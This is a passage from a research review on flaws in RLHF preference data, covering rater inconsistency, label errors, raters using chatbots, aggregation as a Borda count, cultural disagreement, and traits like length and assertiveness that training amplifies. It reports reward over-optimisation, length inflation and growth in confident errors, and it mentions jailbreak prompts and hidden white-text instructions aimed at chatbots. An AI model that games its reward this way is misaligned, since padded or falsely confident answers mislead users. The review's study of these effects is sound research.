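To see the effect on verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most scored it above 50. The appendix reports that 17 prompts changed verdict when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. It does not show how 18.6% follows from these counts.

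This measure can treat careful distinctions as inconsistency. A rater who gives 20 to a mild request about self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one counts as inconsistent because the scores within that theme are far apart, while a rater who gives 90 to both counts as consistent. The filter may therefore remove some of the more careful raters, which would make the remaining verdicts harsher. The 18.6% shows that verdicts from five people depend heavily on which people they are, but it is weaker evidence that the removed ratings were worse.

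### Objections and the missing experiment

One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues is that a developer can already handle the problem by extending the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability term for each rater or a difficulty term for each item. The researchers accept that such models exist, but argue that the categories need different remedies. In their view, a developer should drop a rating that reflects no preference and rewrite a badly worded question, but a single noise term treats both alike.

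Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the raters' inconsistency, because even people who passed attention checks were inconsistent, and the inconsistency varied with the wording and the type of content. Whatever the cause, screening people in advance looks unpromising, since age, education, politics, psychological measures and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters.

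Repeating items to check a rater's consistency adds little to the cost of a job. The researchers suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people can't easily remember their first answer. On a $5,000 job with 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, though this gives only a rough result. If a rater's true consistency is 80%, a test with 20 repeats will often give a figure anywhere from 65% to 95%. Such a test can identify a rater who answers at random, but it can't reliably rank the others.

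The strongest objection is that RLHF has produced useful models from ratings collected in the ordinary way. Settling how much the inconsistencies matter would require training reward models with and without the suspect ratings and comparing the results. Ghafouri and colleagues did not do this, and they describe the effect of filtering or reweighting ratings on reward models as an open question.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that choices always reflect settled preferences. Participants compared unfamiliar texts, and the experimenter then secretly presented the rejected text as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Someone can judge reliably and still forget the result, so this doesn't show that the same people would have chosen differently on a second attempt. But a developer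 who asks raters to confirm or explain earlier choices may learn little about whether those choices were sound.

### Which ratings to throw away

Tests of filtering have had mixed results. Stiennon and colleagues found that most of their attempts to filter the data made the reward model less accurate. Judgements that raters marked as less confident were less useful for training the model than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the raters who agreed least with the others didn't help either. NVIDIA's filtering of its HelpSteer2 data, however, seemed to improve its reward model slightly.

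Random errors mainly shrink the gaps between scores, so they do less damage than one might expect. Suppose raters would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. If a sixth of the labels are reversed at random, A wins 77% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but A still has the higher score.

Wu found a similar pattern in experiments with reward models of up to 2 billion parameters. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupted before the reward signal halved, and over that range the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer hardly changed. This is reassuring about occasional labeling mistakes, but it also means that the usual accuracy test can miss a serious loss of signal, so developers should also check the size of the gaps between the answers' scores.

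In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) searched for errors in the comparisons that Anthropic had published. They had eight high-scoring reward models judge each pair and counted how many agreed with the original rater.

| Reward models that agreed with the rater | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 8% | 7% |
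| 1 to 3 | 14% | 31% | 19% |
| 4 to 7 | 37% | 39% | 37% |
| All 8 | 42% | 22% | 37% |

For over 25% of the data, most of the eight models disagreed with the rater's label. Those labels are not necessarily wrong, because the models also disagreed with each other on 56% of the pairs, which suggests that many pairs were close or ambiguous.

To help explain these numbers, three people rejudged 160 of the pairs, with the option of calling both replies good or both bad. When all eight models had disagreed with the original rater, the three people often did too, and Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of those reversals to plain mistakes by the original rater. In one case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

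Mistakes explained only 2% of the disagreements among the three people. More often, they had different standards for what counted as good enough, gave weight to different qualities, or faced a question that depended on personal taste. In the harmlessness data, they often called both replies bad, which the original task had not allowed. A developer could correct the dog label, but relabelling can't produce a good answer when both replies are harmful.

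Yeh and colleagues then built an automatic cleaning method around these findings. GPT-4 judged a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on the cleaned data to be as good as or better than one trained on the original data in 77% of cases. However, reward models of the kind used for cleaning often learn from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, so the cleaning may have moved the data partly towards GPT-4's preferences. The result shows that filtering can improve a model by GPT-4's standard, but human judgments of the two models would be stronger evidence.

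### When conditions shift everyone's judgement

Voting and filtering rely on comparing raters with each other, so they can miss a change that affects all of them. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for one such change. They hypothesize that people who work for long periods under strain, or on distressing material, come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They have no data from raters to show this. They rely mainly on reports about content moderation, a related job, and say that the evidence for preference rating is limited.

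More raters wouldn't fix the problem. Suppose raters are under strain for 20% of judgements, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. Overall support for that reply rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, whether the developer has a hundred raters or a hundred thousand. The Bradley-Terry reward gap between the two replies rises from 0 to 0.12. If β is 0.1, the ideal formula for the trained policy then multiplies the odds of the comforting reply over its rival by 3.3.

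Raters who work under shared conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within each group. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, each group provides as much information as fewer than ten independent raters, and the whole workforce provides as much as about 48. The correlation is an assumed value, because nobody has measured it among RLHF raters.

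The proposed audit would check whether ratings drift during a work session, change after a run of disturbing prompts, or shift for many raters at the same time. It would have to account for changes in the prompts, the model and the instructions, and would need timestamps and rater identifiers, which public datasets often lack. Outsiders could test public chatbots for unusual warmth in response to distress, but a company may have intended that tone.

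Developers can already run a simpler check by repeating the same kind of comparison over time. In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare summaries from the same early model with human-written ones, and tracked how often raters chose each. Because the sources of the summaries stayed the same, a change in that rate would have suggested that the raters' standards were shifting. The rate stayed roughly constant. This check can detect drift over weeks, but not a bias present from the first batch.

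### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who pastes the task into a chatbot also undermines these checks. The most direct evidence from a comparison task comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), where annotators chose between two AI-written research plans. During a pilot, the researchers caught one annotator using a language model. They added warnings to the guidelines, along with instructions in white text that a person wouldn't see but a chatbot would read if someone pasted in the whole document. They also had the annotation service enforce a strict ban on language models. This shows that the problem occurs in preference data, but one case isn't enough to estimate how common it is.

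The wider evidence concerns written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed a language model had written. The share was 60% among those with over five years' experience, which may mean newer researchers miss some cases. The paper also cites earlier estimates that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and that 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

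These figures don't transfer directly to comparisons. Choosing an answer takes one click, so a chatbot saves less typing, although it could still save a lot of reading. A click also leaves less evidence that a chatbot was used. The most common warning signs in the survey were AI-like writing and unusually fast work, each named by 64% of the researchers who had seen the problem. Only speed would be visible when a rater just picks an answer. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that even with text to examine, nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from assisted ones.

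Agreement rates are a poor way to detect raters who use chatbots. If a third of judgements came from the same chatbot, and raters otherwise agreed 72% of the time, the rate would rise only to about 75%. A developer might take the increase as a sign of better rater training. Those judgements would also share the chatbot's errors, so extra votes would add less information than they appeared to.

Checks against trusted answers could even favour raters who secretly submit a language model's answers as their own. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 US crowdworkers each classified 20 texts from one of several published studies. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting and added checks for bots. The crowdworkers matched human coders' answers less often than language models did. On tasks like these, a rater who passed on a model's answers would look better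 than an honest one, though the tasks involved classification rather than preferences.

Among the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues who had both expected and tried to prevent the problem, 68% had used warnings and 61% attention checks. Only 32% had disabled copying and pasting, and a determined worker can get around that block with a second device. Of those who had seen the problem, 57% excluded suspect answers, while 14% kept them without any special treatment. Excluding answers is risky because a false accusation can cost an honest worker their pay.

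Some projects let raters use AI openly. *PrivacyAlign* had raters record their labels, their preference and a written reason before showing them an AI-generated comparison of the two responses, after which they could revise their answers. The comparison could help raters notice details they had missed, and their first answers were still their own unless they had already consulted a chatbot elsewhere.

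## Whose judgements the model learns

Repeated items and extra votes can expose raters who are inconsistent or make mistakes. They are less useful when two careful raters disagree because they want different things from a chatbot. The standard reward model gives each answer a single score, so training turns even lasting disagreements into one ranking that most raters may not share.

### How a majority can lose

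Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose raters compare these two replies with a third that only lists helplines. The numbers are invented:

- 60% of raters like the religious reply (A) best, then the secular reply (B), then the list (C).
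- 40% like the secular reply (B) best, then the list (C), then the religious reply (A).

Most raters prefer A to B. But if every pair comes up equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the comparisons gives B the highest score, 1.55, against 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first reply | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A (religious) or B (secular) | 60% | 42% |
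| A (religious) or C (list) | 60% | 78% |
| B (secular) or C (list) | 100% | 82% |

The scores rank the replies by average win rate. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%. A wins 60% against each of the other two, so it ranks below B, but it would come first if the list were removed. The difference in scores matters in training because, with β at 0.1, the ideal formula for the trained policy multiplies the odds of the secular reply over the religious one by about 21.

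Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. Their term "hidden context" covers anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. When there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any score to any answer, and raters who compare every pair equally often.

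Real datasets rarely meet the last condition, so the result is harder to predict. In the example, A takes first place once more than half of the comparisons are between A and B. A developer who collects on-policy data could cause this by accident. If training stops the model from writing bare lists, the next batch will mostly compare A with B, and the ranking will flip even though no rater has changed their mind.

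A reasonable defence of the Borda count is that the secular reply may be the better compromise, since everyone puts it first or second while 40% put the religious one last. But the secular reply won because the raters happened to be shown a poor third answer, not because the developer chose it as a compromise.

Ordinary mistakes cause less trouble. Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by their average value to the raters. The order can go wrong when an answer matters much more to some people than to others. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of value from reading about it and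 20% gain 20 points, mentioning the grant adds 3.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons count against it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. Asking raters how strong each preference is would help in this case, but they warn that giving extreme preferences more weight could be dangerous in other cases.

Raters can also gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer the religious reply (A) claimed to like the list (C) better than the secular reply (B), A would win with an average win rate of 60%, against 50% for C and 40% for B. Hired raters seldom have a reason to do this, but campaigners whose feedback helps train a public chatbot might.

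### How much a rater's background explains

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) designed *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to find out where people disagree. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. These included about 300 people each from the UK and the US, roughly matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants first described their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. Each then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and participants scored each answer on a 100-point scale with the numbers hidden. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation.

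The models' ranking varied with who was rating them and what the conversation was about. Relative to the overall ranking, one of Google's models fell four places among US participants, a Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. But random groups of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. Participants also chose different topics, which can favour one model over another. Older participants, for example, asked more about elections and travel. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing near-identical prompts from different people, such as questions about whether God exists, and found that the scores still differed.

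The researchers then simulated letting a small group from the US sample pick its favourite model, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 picked worse models than groups of 100. All-male groups chose worse for the population as a whole. Groups of 100 white people chose slightly better for the whole population than representative groups of the same size, but worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared beside three random others, so even a perfectly representative group would have picked a model that most people didn't like best.

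A much larger study found that age mattered most. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two of 28 models at once and choose between them. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. These shifts may overstate the differences in opinion, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a slight change in opinion can move one of them several places. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and led among older users in both countries. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells access to samples like these.

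In both studies the participants chose their own topics. Zhang and colleagues instead used a fixed set of 60 everyday requests and showed 20 of them to each of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each request, people picked one of four answers, three of which the researchers had written or edited to express different values. They used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. Every country had many people at each end of both scales, so a developer who assumed that everyone in a country shared the same values would misjudge many of them.

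*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) estimates how much raters' backgrounds explain differences in their safety ratings. The researchers screened 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that gave both raters' demographics and their countries. In each dataset, they estimated how strict or lenient every rater was. Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity explained about 5% of the differences between raters on average. Grouping raters' countries into broad cultural zones also explained about 5%, nearly all of it in addition to what the demographics explained. About nine-tenths of the variation in strictness was therefore between raters with similar recorded backgrounds.

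This calculation can miss disagreements about particular items, because two groups may be equally strict overall but object to different things. To find such items, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups along the two value scales. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items were probably unsafe according to one group and safe according to the others. For instance, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to a comment that began "Disgusting!" and attacked the Roman Catholic Church, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

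The 10% figure is rough. A group could qualify with as few as three raters, so some differences will be due to chance, and the researchers usually counted any score above "completely safe" as unsafe. With a stricter statistical threshold, the share fell to about 3%. Even so, a developer who recruited from only one cultural group could miss a noticeable number of problems even if no rater made a mistake.

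### Whether the trained model changes

Differences between how groups of raters judge answers may not change the model. Training might average these differences out, or they might concern answers that the model rarely writes. The best test is to train a separate model on each group's ratings of the same answers.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person read five answers that a model without safety training had given to prompts about gender, and scored them from 1 to 5 on qualities including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.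 These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in average scores.

The researchers then trained separate versions of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
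|---|---|---|
| Liberals rather than conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White rather than Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women rather than men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The raters' identity therefore changed the models by about 3 to 5 percentage points. This is modest for toxicity, which training on everyone's ratings reduced by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. The choice of group mattered more for emotional awareness, which training on everyone's ratings raised by only 0.083. Neither effect carried over to the other quality. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings made no clear difference to emotional awareness.

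These scores reflect GPT-4o-mini's judgements of emotional awareness, which agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. They don't show whether conservatives would prefer the model trained on conservatives' ratings. To find out, the researchers would have needed to bring people from each group back to judge the finished models.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, and taking the majority's rating by 0.158. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. The larger amount of training data from keeping every rating doesn't fully explain these differences, because averaging leaves one rating per answer and did almost as well. An average preserves some information that a majority vote discards, such as the fact that a third of raters found an answer toxic.

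A second experiment changed the mix of raters instead of separating the groups. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) started with the 1,394 PRISM participants who had usable comparisons. They picked a panel of 145 by sortition, the lottery within demographic quotas used for citizens' assemblies. The panel matched the US population on seven traits, such as age, religion and education. They trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the panel's comparisons and another on everyone's. GPT-5.2 compared the models' answers against principles written by a sample of the US public, and chose the panel's model 61.8% of the time.

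Better representation probably did not cause most of this gain. The researchers also trained a model on all 1,394 people's comparisons, weighting each person by their chance of being selected for the panel. This gives the same training objective as a panel, averaged over many lotteries, but the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time. The single panel may have been a lucky draw, or its advantage may come from how the models were trained. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's 5,737 comparisons were each used about 20 times and the full set's 57,750 only twice. The panel's model still came first after a shorter run, but none of the five main conditions used a random panel of the same size. The panel's match with the US population was also partly nominal, because only 56 of its 145 members were in the US part of the study.

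Evidence from training is consistent with the theory. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked how a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) handled test comparisons from the majority and the minority. As training went on, the model increasingly favoured the answers the majority had chosen. On the minority's comparisons, it already favoured the answers the minority had rejected, and this preference also grew stronger.

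### Ways to keep more than one view, and their costs

A developer who wants a model to reflect several groups first needs candidate answers that differ in the relevant way. Raters can't express a preference for a religious reply if every candidate is secular. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer their survey's requests, and in English nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. The range of values the models covered matched only 41% of the people surveyed. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, 15% of the sets included a traditional answer.

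To remedy this, they asked one model for four answers at once with the instruction to "represent diverse values", which raised the figure to 60%. To test the effect on training, they used a GPT-4o judge to pick whichever answer best fitted a chosen value. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers barely moved a model towards that value, but with the more varied answers, the trained model beat the original about 70–90% of the time. However, the varied answers are less like what the model would normally write, so the developer loses some of the benefit of on-policy data.

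Zhang and colleagues then used this method to collect Community Alignment, the largest open multilingual dataset of human preferences at its release. It holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and two-thirds are in languages other than English. Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, while PRISM's raters earned £9. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt.

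**Representative samples** are the most familiar response. They stop a group that happens to be the majority among the raters from deciding for everyone else. But the reward model still produces one ranking, and a minority that makes up 40% of the population will make up 40% of the sample and can still be outvoted. Representative sampling can also require leaving out much of the data. Quotas limited Sana and colleagues' panel to 145 members, which meant setting aside nine-tenths of the comparisons. Weighting keeps all the data but risks giving a few people from underrepresented groups a great deal of influence.

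**Separate models** can preserve differences between groups. *PALMs* (2026) describes models trained separately for each country on Community Alignment data, with between 92,348 comparisons (France) and 192,696 (India) per country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes country-specific reward models built from PRISM, which had enough usable comparisons for seven countries. Each extra group needs its own data, and the developer has to record sensitive facts about raters and decide which model each user gets. Because people within a country disagree so much, many users would get a model that suits their neighbours better than it suits them.

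Cheaper substitutes have worked poorly so far. Yang (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that existing reward models poorly matched the opinions of several demographic groups, and that prompting them to take a group's perspective didn't fix this. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models were unreliable at predicting each cultural group's safety verdicts, but more useful for flagging items on which the groups were likely to differ. A developer could then send those items to a varied set of human raters.

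Modelling individuals avoids some of the stereotyping. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) built preference models whose inferences about a person are stated in plain language, so that the person can correct them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, each with about 450 people, these corrections helped predict participants' later choices. But each user has to supply enough choices for the model to learn from, and a developer may not want to satisfy every preference.

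**Reward distributions** keep one model but replace each answer's single score with a range. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without labelling which comparisons belonged to which goal. It gave wide ranges where the two goals conflicted. They tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom of its range, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. They did not train a chatbot with the reward model.

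This caution works better for jailbreaks than for minorities. Judging the Pell Grant advice by the bottom of its range would still count against it, because most users slightly dislike it. A range can show a developer that people disagree, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. Other researchers try to make the model's answers vary in the same proportions as people's views, but *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have attempted this.

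**Other voting rules** could replace the accidental Borda count. For example, a developer could choose the answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head vote, which would be the religious reply in the example above. Such an answer doesn't always exist. If a third of raters rank the replies A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, every reply loses to another by two to one. These rules also need several people to judge the same answers, but most datasets have one rater per prompt. The right rule depends partly on the raters' role. Coyne argues that a majority vote suits raters who stand in for the developer, while a developer who wants to capture a community's range of opinion should keep the percentage of raters who preferred each answer.

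**Public consultation** asks people about principles instead of individual answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project Anthropic published in 2023, about 1,000 US adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them, which produced a list of 75 principles. People get a say in the rules without being hired to rate thousands of answers, but the principles are broad, so whoever applies them has to do much of the interpreting. For their evaluation, Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 40 questions for each of the 75 principles and judge the answers.

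### Rules written by developers

One reply to these concerns is that raters no longer settle most contested questions. Developers write rules, and raters or other AI models apply them. If the rules require a chatbot to stay neutral on abortion, a rater who follows them will choose the neutral answer regardless of their own view, so replacing that rater with someone who holds the opposite view should change little.

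Some evidence supports this. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed what five companies had published about six families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. All five companies built their training around being helpful, harmless and truthful. They chose these aims themselves and usually explained little about who decided. NVIDIA and the BeaverTails researchers also settled many disputes in advance by giving their raters detailed guidelines.

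But Chalkidis also found that developers rarely state which aim comes first when two conflict. Someone then has to decide case by case, and if that person is a rater, the decision again depends on the rater's values. Shared definitions don't remove the problem either. Ali and colleagues gave every participant definitions of toxicity and the other qualities being rated, and people still gave different scores in 85% of cases, though even a one-point difference counted.

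Rules also give little guidance on ordinary requests. A developer is unlikely to have a rule on whether to mention faith to someone who is grieving, yet the 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' study leaned the same way on everyday subjects such as travel and writing. This shared leaning could come from the text the models first learned from, the developers' choices or the raters, and the study can't separate these causes.

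The reply is therefore most convincing for refusals and political neutrality, where developers have reason to write explicit rules, and least convincing for tone and emphasis. Where it holds, the choice has passed from the raters to the company's staff, who are no more representative of the public. A developer can check how far its rules determine ratings by having raters from different backgrounds apply them to the same answers. If the groups rate an answer differently, its rating still depends on who the rater is.

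## Length, style and sameness: traits that ratings put into models

Training can give a model habits that its raters would never have asked for. Most raters only slightly prefer longer answers, confident answers or familiar phrases. But training pushes a model towards whatever raises its score, so if a trait can raise the score a little on every prompt, the model may end up showing it nearly all the time.

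### How a slight taste becomes a habit

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the longer answer a score advantage of log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. Under the formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.20/β). If the starting model writes the two answers equally often, the trained policy writes the longer one 88% of the time with β at 0.1, and 98% of the time with β at 0.05.

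| β | Raters choose the longer answer 52% of the time | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy writes it 52% of the time | 55% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

With β at 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split exactly. Any lower value exaggerates it, and OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT.

The calculation leaves out the fact that real answers differ in many ways at once, and an answer that is a full point better will easily outweigh an advantage of 0.20. Training also usually stops well short of the ideal policy. The value of β means little without the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. In one respect the example understates the problem, because it allows only two lengths. A real policy can write answers longer than any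 the raters saw, and the reward model's scores for those answers are guesses.

Those guesses cause over-optimisation. Training can exaggerate a taste even if the reward model measured the 55% perfectly, but over-optimisation depends on the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues found that their summaries eventually got worse with harder training against the reward model. They also saw over-optimisation with ROUGE, an older measure of word overlap. When they generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner than with a reward model, and at a much lower level.

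One reason is that a measure can become less reliable as the text changes. ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitation-trained models, but on only about 50%, no better than guessing, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback. The reward models still agreed with raters on 62% of comparisons between those later summaries.

### Length

A reward model can exaggerate raters' preferences before reinforcement learning begins. Stiennon and colleagues had raters improve summaries with the smallest edits they could. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model. Since people also favored the shorter improvements less often, some of the model's preference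 for length may have come from the ratings, but its drop was more than twice as large as theirs.

Longer summaries can also cover more of the original post instead of just adding padding, and raters saw the clearest improvement in coverage. After the researchers corrected for length, preference for the trained models' summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, but raters still chose the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over an imitation-trained model of the same size. The remaining two-thirds is good evidence that the model learned more from the ratings than to write longer summaries.

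Length may account for much of the improvement that RLHF brings to chatbots. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based on answer length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. The improvement may still be real, since people may want more detail than the starting model gave them. But a developer can't attribute a gain to raters' finer judgements until it has compared answers of similar length.

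Length bias has persisted. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the correlation between an answer's length and its score ranged from 0.27 to 0.47 across four reward models, and a correction to the scores didn't lower it for any of them. Some correlation is reasonable if longer answers are often better, but *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that a model can do without much of the extra text. Ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average length of answers from Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a set of difficult user requests. A method that rescaled the reward according to length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while still raising the model's score on the same requests from 77.2 to 92.8.

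A simple penalty on length can do harm. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. At the milder of two settings, a 200-token answer lost 8 points. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy. The researchers conclude that the penalty shifted the pressure of training from length to another trait that the reward model favoured.

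### Confident answers and missed errors

Confidence is a risky trait to reward because it affects whether raters notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some requests carried hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously, and others to use complex or simple language. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the quality of 1,500 answers, marked their errors, and scored how assertive and complex they sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

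Crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Caution also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, but the researchers excluded refusals from this comparison. The study's main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they both proposed the hypothesis and supplied the reference answers.

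Complex language was less of a problem. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the researchers' own checks found fewer in the complex ones.

Errors that raters catch may barely affect their overall rating. In an earlier part of the study, one group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts for quality and another marked ten types of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in answers that the researchers had paired with the wrong request, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgements, so asking about accuracy and style separately may not fully prevent one from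 affecting the rating of the other.

Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show whether an assertive tone raised the ratings or better answers sounded more assured, but a reward model trained on the ratings can learn the association in either case. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for traits that distinguish chosen from rejected answers. In the data that Anthropic released from its helpful and harmless assistant, an answer that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question was 14 percentage points less likely to be chosen, after correcting for length. Raters may have had good reason to dislike evasive answers, but a model trained on their choices could learn not to express uncertainty.

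There is less evidence that training on ratings makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models in Hosking and colleagues' study at the same level of rated quality, but it is a single model and differed from the others in many ways. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Llama and Mistral models through each stage of training, with 22,267 questions per stage, and found up to 13.7 times as many confident errors after the later stages. It measured confidence by how strongly a model's probabilities favour one answer, which can differ from how assured the model sounds. Confident errors also kept increasing during training on automatic checks of correctness, which involves no raters, so human taste can't be the whole explanation.

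### Familiar answers

A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of this sameness to raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to trust what is easy to read, so raters may favour conventional text even when it is no better.

To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The pairs came from HelpSteer, the first dataset in NVIDIA's series. The researchers measured how typical each answer was by the probability a foundation model assigned to its text. Raters scored the more typical answers as more helpful, and the result held with two foundation models. The pairs matched only on correctness, so the more typical answers may also have been clearer or better organised. In that case, raters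 were partly rewarding a real quality.

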